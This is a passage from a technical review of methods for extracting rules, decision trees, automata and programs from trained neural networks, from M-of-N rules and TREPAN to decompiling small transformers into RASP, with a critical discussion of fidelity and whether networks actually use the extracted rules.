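5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and weighted conditions.
6. Where possible, rewrite it as M-of-N rules without weights.

In their example, a unit has four connections with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. Two strong inputs give 12.2, which is enough, while one strong input and all four weak ones give only 10.5. The weak inputs never matter, so the unit's rule is "2 of the 3 strong inputs".

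Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences of 57 bases. The experts' rules had recognised none of the promoters. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that cells cut out when making proteins. The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. An older kind of method, which lists sets of inputs sufficient to make each unit fire, produced over 300 rules for each problem, and its rules agreed with the network about 87% of the time.

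For promoters, the M-of-N method reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One requires three of five particular bases at fixed positions. Several others keep numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky". But the rules did show that the trained network no longer used one group of the experts' conditions, those about the twist of the DNA.

The rules had high fidelity overall, but when the network misclassified a training example, they made the same mistake only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. On new splice junctions, the rules were more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction removing weak connections that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. Removing them helps a biologist who wants good predictions, but it makes the rules a poor guide to the network's errors.

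Finding rules in a network is also less surprising when KBANN built the network from rules than when it started from random weights. A more demanding test used an artificial problem with a known answer. Each of 432 imaginary figures has six properties, such as head shape and jacket colour, and belongs to the class if exactly two of six listed conditions hold. Ordinary rules need 15 statements with six conditions each, while M-of-N rules can express this as "at least two, and not at least three". Towell and Shavlik built networks from 15 damaged versions of this rule and trained them. Seven versions led to networks that could not learn even the training data. For the other eight, whenever the extracted rules classified all the figures correctly, they were the correct rules. So extraction can recover a real rule from a network that has learned it, at least when the network is small and its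 design suits the method.

### Asking the network for answers

Craven and Shavlik took the pedagogical approach in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that imitates a network. It first replaces the training examples' correct labels with the network's predictions. To choose where another question would help most, it scores each endpoint of the tree by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of examples reach one endpoint and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, the score is 0.04. If 10% reach another and the two disagree on half of them, the score is 0.05, so TREPAN adds a question there first.

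An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with as the tree gets deeper. TREPAN can generate more by drawing a random value for each property, consistent with the answers leading to that point in the tree, and having the network classify the result. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. To form a question, it starts with the best one about a single property, then tries adding conditions to make an M-of-N question. It stops extending a branch when the network classifies nearly all the examples at its endpoint the same way, and stops entirely when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in these tests.

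They compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 | Questions: TREPAN | Questions: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
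| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

These figures come from examples that neither the network nor the tree had seen, so they are more convincing than agreement on training data. The trees are also short, although one M-of-N test can contain several conditions. But the networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. TREPAN also samples each property separately, so it may run the network on combinations of symptoms that no real patient has, and the tree then partly reflects outputs that never matter in practice.

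### Networks with several hidden layers

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen noted in *DeepRED* that most extraction research had focused on networks with a single hidden layer. Their method handles deeper networks by working backwards. It first describes each category by conditions on the last hidden layer, such as "unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 8 is below 0.2". It then replaces each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the inputs.

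Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this becomes unmanageable. Suppose a rule has four conditions and each can be met in five ways. Replacing the conditions and combining the results gives 5⁴ = 625 rules, and the next layer multiplies that number again, so the running time grows exponentially.

ECLAIRE, the method Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, replaces all the conditions of a rule at once. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from the layer's activations. For each of these rules, it then marks which training examples meet all the conditions, and learns new rules that predict this mark from the network's inputs. If ten new rules are enough, the original rule turns into ten rules instead of 625. The final answer comes from a vote among the rules from all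 the layers. The running time grows linearly with the number of layers, but with the standard tree-learner it grows with the cube of the number of examples. On tasks that included breast cancer prognosis and particle physics, they report that ECLAIRE produced smaller and more accurate sets of rules than DeepRED and an improved version of DeepRED, with far less computing.

ECLAIRE gains this speed by ignoring the order of the layers. It uses each layer's activations to suggest rules about the inputs that might work well, but these rules do not record how one layer feeds the next. Readers learn little more about the steps inside the network from ECLAIRE's rules than from TREPAN's, even though people classify ECLAIRE as decompositional.

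### What recent methods achieve

Papers from 2026 report fidelity similar to TREPAN's, sometimes for much larger networks. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules based on features from the internal layers of language models fine-tuned to classify text. With 16 features, the rules agree with the model on at least 90% of new examples when classifying text messages, formality or toxicity. For film reviews, they need 32 features to reach 90.2%. All four tasks have only two possible answers, so rules that agree with the model 90% of the time still leave out a good deal of what it does.

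*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies a simple kind of network that classifies the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On three datasets, its method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, 83.5% with 72 and 99.9% with 31. On the same datasets, an earlier method, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6% with 318 rules, 76.6% with 445 and 69.7% with 153. A long and inaccurate list of rules may therefore only mean that its conditions are badly chosen.

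Some studies infer fidelity from accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how often the rules agree with the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports a network that was right 96.3% of the time and extracted rules that were right 94% of the time, and treats such closeness as a sign of high fidelity. With error rates of 3.7% and 6%, the network and the rules would agree on 97.7% of examples if their errors overlapped as much as possible, but on only 90.3% if they erred on entirely different examples.

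### Looking for short rules layer by layer

All these figures concern a network's final answers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked whether short rules describe the units inside the network. They used image classifiers with two layers that scan small patches of the image, followed by a layer of 128 units and a final layer that scores the categories.

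The search chooses a threshold for each unit and each of its inputs, turning their activity into yes-or-no statements. An input with a negative weight counts when it is off. The search then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tests M-of-N rules on the top input, the top two, the top three and so on, with every possible M. For 128 inputs, this means testing about 8,000 rules, a tiny fraction of the M-of-N rules possible across all subsets of the inputs.

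To score a rule, Odense and d'Avila Garcez add its error E to its complexity C, multiplied by a number β that sets how much they care about simplicity:

L = E + βC

E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. To calculate C, the M-of-N rule is first written out as ordinary rules and their conditions are counted. A "3 of 5" rule becomes ten rules with three conditions each, so the count is 30. C is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of the highest count possible for that number of inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. With β = 0, the search picks the most accurate rule, however long it is. Raising β favors shorter rules and shows how much accuracy is lost by shortening them.

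For one first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes, the most accurate rule was "5 of 13". A small penalty on complexity changed this to "3 of 4", with 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left a single condition, with about five times the error.

The final layer gave the best results. In the abstract, Odense and d'Avila Garcez say that rules with as few as three of the 128 units often exceed 99% accuracy. Their averages for three networks show how little simplicity cost there:

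| Images | Complexity, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothes | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For the digits, a complexity of 0.06 is about that of a "4 of 8" rule, while a rule with a complexity of 0.7 would have more than 10²⁷ conditions if written out in ordinary form. The penalty therefore makes the rules far shorter, with a loss of less than one percentage point.

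Accuracy here means agreement with the network, and each rule decides only whether an input belongs to one category. For a single digit, the rule "always no" would score about 90%, so 98.7% is less impressive than it sounds, though the short rules do remove most of the remaining disagreement.

In the inner layers, the search often found no rule that was both accurate and short. The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe in two of the three networks that Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained on digits. Even when the search did not penalize complexity, some error remained. They suggest that many inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but together noticeably affect the unit. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic.

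The final layer isn't always easy to describe with rules either. The third network's inner layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and the final layer was added afterwards. The abstract lists autoencoders among the successes, but the results section reports that no rule of any complexity described this network's final layer accurately.

Their search might have missed better rules, since it relies on the ranking by weight and considers only M-of-N rules. On small networks, though, it did only one to three percentage points worse than CORELS, a program that finds the best possible rules of a given kind. A bigger limitation is that they looked for a rule for each unit. If networks store features as directions shared by many units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a unit may have no short rule even though the features do. The study is therefore good evidence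 against short rules for individual inner units, but weaker evidence against rules of every kind.

### When the conditions are unexplained units

A short, accurate rule for the final layer might be "if at least three of units 12, 40, 77 and 101 are above their thresholds, the digit is a 7". Unlike a rule from TREPAN, it refers to real parts of the network, so an experimenter could switch off unit 40 and see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. But readers can't learn from it what makes an image a 7 until someone explains what the four units respond to. Explaining that means examining the inner layers, where Odense and d'Avila Garcez could not find satisfactory rules.

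The final layer is, unsurprisingly, the simplest to describe, because it only adds up weighted activities and compares the totals. For that to work, the earlier layers must already have made the categories easy to tell apart. A short rule for the final layer therefore leaves out most of the computation.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules separately, using the network's real activations as input. If the rules for all the layers were joined, each layer's rules would instead receive the output of the rules before them, and Odense warns that errors would build up from layer to layer. He and d'Avila Garcez recommend using rules for the final layer and other methods, such as highlighting the relevant parts of an image, to explain the units in those rules. On the face photographs, though, highlighting did not reveal what the units represented.

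Doctors supplied the conditions in MYCIN's rules and knew what they meant. The features in *J-Miner*'s rules come from inside a model, so 16 of them are not an explanation until someone finds out what each one represents.

### Imitating a network and describing how it works

Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training examples and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. It contains no rule about heart disease, yet TREPAN might produce a short tree that agrees with it 94% of the time. Extracting the same tree from a network would therefore not show that the network contains such a rule.

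Researchers call a model that imitates another a surrogate. A faithful surrogate supports the opening section's claim that rules can describe a network, but not the claim that the network uses them. This holds even if the rules are correct and exhaustive, which *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines as allowing at most one output for every possible input. Networks that obey the same rules can still work differently inside, like the two adding programs.

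Fidelity on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee fidelity on unusual ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the final layer of the digit network with their most complex rules and tried 1,000 images altered slightly to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, and the rules got 376 right. This may be useful for defending networks against such attacks, but rules with 99.6% fidelity on ordinary digits disagreed with the network on more than a third of the altered images.

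### Rudin's case for building readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation would be wrong about some cases. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, adds that these errors may be systematic and invisible to people who rely on the explanation.

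TREPAN's decision tree for heart disease disagrees with the network about roughly six patients in 100. For those patients, a doctor who consulted the tree would read an explanation of a diagnosis the network did not make. Even when the tree and the network agree, they may reach the diagnosis in different ways.

Craven and Shavlik's results suggest that training a network first can help people obtain a good readable model. In all four tasks, the tree they extracted from a network was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. For heart disease, the gap was almost 11 percentage points. For protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree had only ten questions and was slightly more accurate than the C4.5 tree, which had 155.

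Rudin could accept this. A hospital could throw the network away and use the tree, and fidelity to the network would no longer matter. The comparison also used learning programs of the time. CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, searches for the best possible list of rules instead of choosing one question at a time, and a learner of that kind might close the gap. But CORELS ran out of memory on a small DNA network in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's tests. The reply to Rudin is stronger for images and language, where nobody has a short list of rules that performs as well as a network.

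The dispute is about which model people should use. A readable model might do a task as well as a network even if the two work differently, so neither side's case depends on whether trained networks are rule systems.

### Networks that people can read as formulas

Networks can also be changed so that their rules are easier to extract. *Bern2Edge* (2026) gives the units a special activation function and reports sets of 24 to 46 rules that are 82.9% to 84.2% accurate. Leandro trains networks whose weights can be read directly as a logical formula.

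The method uses a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz invented, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

The ReLU unit in the opening section's example computes exactly this "and", so the logic also covers inputs between 0 and 1, which the unit's ordinary rule did not.

Leandro's units keep their output between 0 and 1, and training pushes their weights towards −1, 0 or 1. A weight of −1 negates an input, and a weight of 0 removes it. The unit's constant term, b, decides the operation. For three inputs with weight 1, b = −2 gives "and", and b = 0 gives "or". With b = −1 and inputs of 0 or 1, the unit fires when at least two inputs are active, which is a "2 of 3" rule. No single "and" or "or" expresses this rule, so the method must break such a unit into smaller ones, and it sometimes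 finds only an approximate formula.

If every unit fits, the formula describes exactly what the network computes and how it computes it. The network then uses the rules by construction, as MYCIN did. But this is because the training method forces the weights into this form, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training does the same.

Deeper networks can have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Leandro also proves that the unit joining such a shortcut to the layer's output always computes "and" or "or", whatever the layer has learned. This makes the connection readable, but the layer itself may still be unreadable, just as a short rule for a final layer can have conditions that nobody understands.

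Across tests on six datasets, Leandro counts only one formula as an exact reading of its network. The formula comes from another problem about the imaginary figures and amounts to "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour". It classifies 97.2% of the 432 figures correctly. Leandro attributes the other 2.8% to deliberate errors in the data, but more likely the formula omits part of the class definition. The problem defines the class as figures with a green jacket and a sword, or with a jacket that isn't blue and a body that isn't octagonal. If the formula refers to blue jackets and octagonal bodies, it captures only the second half of that definition, and the missing half accounts for exactly 12 figures, or 2.8%. A formula can therefore be an exact description of a network that has learned only part of the rule.

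The loss of accuracy is large. Leandro used the same collection of 303 heart patients as Craven and Shavlik, though the two studies divided the patients into training and test sets differently. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary network classified 84.5% of new patients correctly, and their extracted tree 81.8%. Leandro's three training methods averaged between 57% and 61% over ten runs each. One formula with five medical measurements reached 85%, but it must be an exception, because the method that produced it scored exactly 60% in all ten of the runs behind its average. Leandro attributes that score to networks that give every patient the same answer.

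The methods so far handle only yes-or-no classification, and even the fastest becomes impractical for very large networks. The largest dataset tested had 111 inputs per example, about a seventh of the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

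## Whether automata and programs can be recovered from networks that process sequences

The classifiers in the previous section take a fixed number of inputs, so a list of rules about those inputs can cover every case. Sentences and computer code have no fixed length, so rules for them have to state what to do at each step, however long the sequence is. Researchers therefore look for small automata or programs instead of lists of conditions.

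### From a recurrent network to an automaton

Before transformers, researchers mostly used recurrent networks for sequences. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a state h, which is a list of numbers. After each symbol x, it computes a new state h′ = g(h, x), using the same function g at every step. A final part of the network turns the last state into an answer, such as "valid" or "invalid".

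A finite automaton works the same way, except that it has only a fixed number of possible states. Suppose an automaton has to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. Four states are enough:

- A: the string has just begun, or the last symbol was a 1.
- B: the string ends in exactly one 0.
- C: the string ends in exactly two 0s.
- D: three 0s in a row have occurred.

The automaton is a small system of rules such as "if the state is B and the next symbol is 0, go to C" and "if the state is B and the next symbol is 1, go to A". No rule leads out of D. If the states of a recurrent network fell into four groups that followed these rules, the automaton would describe how the network computes as well as what it outputs.

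In the 1990s, Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others looked for such groups. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The method divides the range of each number in the network's state into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of states into boxes. It starts from the box containing the initial state, tries each symbol, notes which box the network moves to, and repeats this from each new box until it finds no more. Each box becomes a state of the automaton, and a single sample from the box determines its transitions.

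The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of values in the state. Omlin and Giles's networks had states of eight numbers, so q = 2 gives 2⁸ = 256 boxes, but a state of 50 numbers gives about 10¹⁵. Other researchers collected the states a network reached and sorted them into k groups with k-means clustering, which requires choosing k in advance.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, warned that these methods can return "illusory finite state descriptions" because the observer's measurements are discrete and because a network's later states can depend sensitively on its initial state.

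A made-up network illustrates the problem with discrete measurements. Its state is one number, which starts at 1, halves with each opening bracket and doubles with each closing bracket. The network calls a string balanced if the number ends at 1 and never exceeds 1. An observer who divides the range from 0 to 1 into eight equal intervals can tell nesting depths 0 to 3 apart, because their values (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) lie in different intervals. All greater depths fall into the lowest interval, so the observer reports an automaton with five states. With 16 intervals, the observer reports six. The network has neither five nor six states, and the count depends only on how finely the observer measures.

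No finite automaton can track brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a state for every depth. Wiles, Blair and Bodén report in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can recognize. Any finite automaton extracted from such a network must be wrong about some strings.

A system that doubles its state at each step and drops the whole-number part is sensitive to small differences in its starting state. The states 0.30 and 0.31 both start below 0.5 and stay on the same side of 0.5 as each other for five steps, but after the sixth they are at 0.20 and 0.84. If an extraction method puts 0.30 and 0.31 in one box and samples only one of them, its automaton will eventually be wrong about the other.

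The objection does not rule out automata altogether. Wiles and colleagues also say that a recurrent network can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of its state space. But an observer can always divide a state space into regions and draw transitions between them, so an extracted automaton is evidence about the network only if it stays correct on strings that were not used to choose the regions.

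### Extraction by questions and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues avoided choosing the boxes in advance by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered directly by running the trained network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct for every string and, if not, which string it gets wrong.

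Nobody can run a network on infinitely many strings, so the method checks only approximately whether the automaton proposed by L\* matches the network. It builds a second, coarser automaton by grouping the network's internal states, starting with all of them in one group, and compares the two automata. When they classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If the second automaton is wrong, its groups are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

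This answers part of Kolen's objection. Every state in the final automaton exists because the network treats particular strings differently, so a badly chosen set of boxes cannot add states. However, even when the two automata agree completely, both may differ from the network. In one test, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method worked well on simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard test set that includes the language without three 0s in a row. It also recovered the exact language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata. The method that divides the states into boxes in advance did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its incomplete automata often had over 60,000 states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite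 Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead merged states that behave alike and reported faithful automata for all seven languages.

With balanced brackets, the result looks more like the one for the made-up network. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings with brackets up to 11 deep. Every automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The search reached depth 8 within their 400-second time limit, so that depth reflects how far the search got, not a limit they found in the network.

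One of the networks had classified all of its more than 44,000 training examples correctly, but near the end of the search the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

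The email network shows that fidelity can be misleading. The rules for email addresses described the network with 100% fidelity on the test set, yet the network was not using them. The method did not find a short alternative either. After almost three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose answers on the training examples were close to random.

Even a correct automaton from this method mainly supports the claim that rules can describe the network's behavior. L\* builds the automaton from the network's outputs, much as TREPAN builds a decision tree, and the method uses the internal states only to search for counterexamples.

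### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer has no single state that it passes from one token to the next, because each token can draw on all the earlier ones. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language, RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects positions in the sequence and another combines the values there, as an attention head does. A third changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP block.

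Later researchers conjectured that if a short RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on inputs longer than any seen in training, which is called length generalization. They reasoned that training finds the program, which works at any length. But the existence of such a program does not show that a trained transformer contains it.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to extract RASP programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. Earlier researchers had recovered such programs from transformers that a compiler had built from RASP, which resembles finding rules in a KBANN network.

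Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program. A token's initial vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The query and the key behind an attention score therefore each have a token part and a position part, and the score is the sum of four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product has its own line in the program. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the rewriting can continue through later layers and give each route through the network its own variable.

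One operation gets in the way. Before each component, a transformer normalizes the stream x by subtracting its average x̄ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, and then applies learned constants γ and β:

(x − x̄)/σ · γ + β

Since σ depends on everything in the stream, the routes no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed multiplier γ′ can take the place of γ/σ:

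(x − x̄) · γ′ + β

If this makes no difference to the network's output, they prove that the program and the network give the same output for every input.

The program has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, because each of the four heads makes a new copy of every variable and the MLP block then doubles the total. In the fourth layer, each head compares every one of 2,000 variables with every other, which alone takes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines.

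This program exists whatever the network has learned, just as every ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree. Evidence that the network has learned an algorithm therefore has to come from how much of the program is unnecessary.

### Cutting the program down

To find out, Huang and colleagues intervene on the network. They replace connections with constants and train a set of switches, one per connection, to keep this quantity as small as possible:

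D + λN

D measures how far the pruned network's output differs from the original's, N is the number of connections left, and λ sets how much brevity matters, as β does in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's search. The method first prunes connections between whole heads and blocks, then expands only what remains, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. While pruning, it also fits the fixed multipliers that replace the standard deviations.

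They then try to replace the remaining operations with primitives, which are named operations from a library. For example, the primitive "k == q" selects positions where the key equals the query. If no primitive works, a person has to interpret the operation's numbers.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to 150 tokens long. The program must give the same answer as the network at every position they trained the network on. If it differs from the network on one token when copying a 70-token string, the whole string counts as a mismatch.

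### A program for copying a string

One of the networks learned to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. Given a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator, it has to continue with 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. The extracted program does the following:

1. At each position, select the position just before it.
2. Store the token found there as a1, so that every position has a record of the preceding token.
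3. Select the positions where a1 equals the current token.
4. Store the token found there as a2.
5. Output a2, or the end marker if there is no token to output.

Suppose the network has already produced 14 and 23. The current token is 23, and only the position of the 6 in the original string has 23 in its record, so the program outputs 6. The current token is then 6, and the program finds the 9. The program treats the separator specially, which makes the copy begin with the first number.

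In effect, the program applies a rule with variables: if the current token is x, and y followed x earlier, output y. The rule works for all 150 numbers in the vocabulary and does not depend on the length of the string. The program's two rounds of selecting and storing correspond to the network's two layers, which have one head each. Researchers have found the same pattern, known as an induction head, in large language models.

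The program also shows when this method of copying must fail. If 23 occurs twice, once before 6 and once before 9, step 3 selects two positions and nothing in the program determines which number comes next. For strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs do not, Huang and colleagues found a program that uses the last two tokens instead of one. For random strings of only two symbols, where even long sequences repeat, none of their networks learned to copy strings longer than those in training.

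### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they tried many combinations of network size and training settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs. In the table, a task counts as generalizing if that network was right on at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Decompiled, among tasks that generalized | Decompiled, among tasks that did not |
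|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The eight algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting up from one number to another, and several kinds of copying. The three tasks on which the networks did not generalize were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

The difference also appeared between networks trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues could decompile a two-layer network that got 99.3% of the longest inputs right, but not a one-layer network that learned to count perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens and got none of the longest inputs right.

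Decompiling a one-layer and a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string produced programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. Both programs could be simplified to the same three lines. The first line averages over all the tokens so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string. The second turns the shares into scores, and the third predicts the symbol with the highest score.

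Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. An automaton could do this with one state for each depth from 0 to 4 and one more for invalid strings. The network instead calculates each symbol's share of the sequence so far. After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are ¼, ½ and ¼. Because the start marker occurs only once, dividing the difference between the two bracket shares by the start marker's share gives the current depth, here (½ − ¼) ÷ ¼ = 1. The program allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

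Huang and colleagues could not have determined from the network's answers alone whether it resembled the automaton or this program. They derived the program from the network's weights and tested its parts by intervention, so it is evidence for the claim about use. The evidence is imperfect because the program describes a modified network that usually behaves like the original. To get the program, they changed the normalization and often retrained MLP blocks as separate pieces.

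### Whether failure means there is no program

Huang and colleagues regard their failures to recover a program as a scientific insight about the networks rather than a defect of the method. They argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on heuristics, partial rules that help on some inputs but not others, so there is no short program to find.

Their prediction that they would find programs in networks that generalize could have failed, but it held for 17 of the 22 tasks on which networks generalized. They found no program for the six tasks on which networks did not generalize. But the method's failure to find a program is much weaker evidence that none exists. It failed on five languages on which networks did generalize. One is the set of strings without three 0s in a row, for which Weiss and colleagues had recovered the correct automaton from a recurrent network almost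 immediately. Another is brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be surprising if a network for depth three needed a completely different solution.

The normalization was the obstacle for these five languages, because the networks stopped behaving as before when a fixed multiplier replaced the division by σ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can therefore miss a short program. Another explanation for one of the five comes from theory, since a dialect of RASP based on counting cannot express that language.

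Some of the other failures occurred because the program had to match the network on longer inputs too. The researchers retested six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones. When the program had to match the network only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. Those three evidently had a compact solution for the lengths in their training data. For the other three, even the relaxed test produced almost no matches.

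Repeating the training from ten random starting points also weakened the link between generalizing and yielding a program. On the task of finding the majority symbol in each of three interleaved strings, none of the ten networks generalized, but two yielded programs. On copying strings with unique pairs, all ten generalized, but only seven yielded programs, and these were of four different kinds. On finding the most frequent symbol, all ten networks yielded the same program.

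Another possible weakness is that people chose the primitives beforehand, knowing which algorithms to expect. A library that contains "k == q − 1" makes it easy to find programs that look at the previous token. The choice of primitives didn't cause the failures, which occurred before the method tried any of them. It also isn't the main reason for the successes, since primitives replaced only 34% of the selection operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP operations.

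Most operations in the extracted programs are still tables of learned numbers or learned functions that a person has to interpret, so the number of lines understates how much a reader has to take in. In the sorting program, for example, one line contains a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, more than 20,000 entries in all. The pattern is easy to see when the table is plotted. The highest entries are those where the key is slightly larger than the query, so the program picks the next number up.

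All of these networks were small, with at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest it might contain short programs for individual tasks.

### Networks designed for extraction

Other researchers change the network to make extraction easier. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen introduced Transformer Programs, transformers whose design is restricted enough that a fixed procedure can translate them into code after training. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Weights to Code* with a network they call the Discrete Transformer.

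To avoid superposition, the Discrete Transformer replaces the usual residual stream with a list of separate numbers, to which each component appends its result. An attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each small MLP can read only two numbers and produce one. At the start of training, each component reads a blend of many entries, and training gradually narrows this blend until the component reads specific ones.

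Zhang and colleagues then identify each part separately. For an attention head, they test whether it always attends to the position a fixed number of steps back, or always to the largest or smallest value in a recent stretch. For an MLP, they collect its inputs and outputs and run a program that searches for a formula to fit them. Finally, they work backwards from the output and combine the pieces into Python code.

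One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The raw code subtracts 0.41 from each bit, multiplies the results together and by 3.57, subtracts 0.61 and mixes the outcome with the original bits in odd proportions. Few readers would recognise the task from this. After algebraic simplification and rounding, the code reduces to

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. For finding the larger of two numbers, the result was x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

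The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They were 99% accurate on binary addition and 98% on balanced brackets, but only 67% on a task called div_3 and 2% on one called magnetic. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the benchmark favoured the method.

As with Leandro's logical formulas, success here provides little evidence about ordinary networks. For example, when Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from the network that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to use an attention head that copies the larger one. Both versions give the right answers, but their methods differ because of a choice the designers made.

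Zhang and colleagues also say that, under these restrictions, tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, whereas the three-line program for finding the most frequent symbol combines that information in a single step.

### Rules for the attention heads of a language model

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model in this way, but in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They first broke the activations down into features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. They then tried to predict, from the features entering a head, when a particular feature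 would appear in its output.

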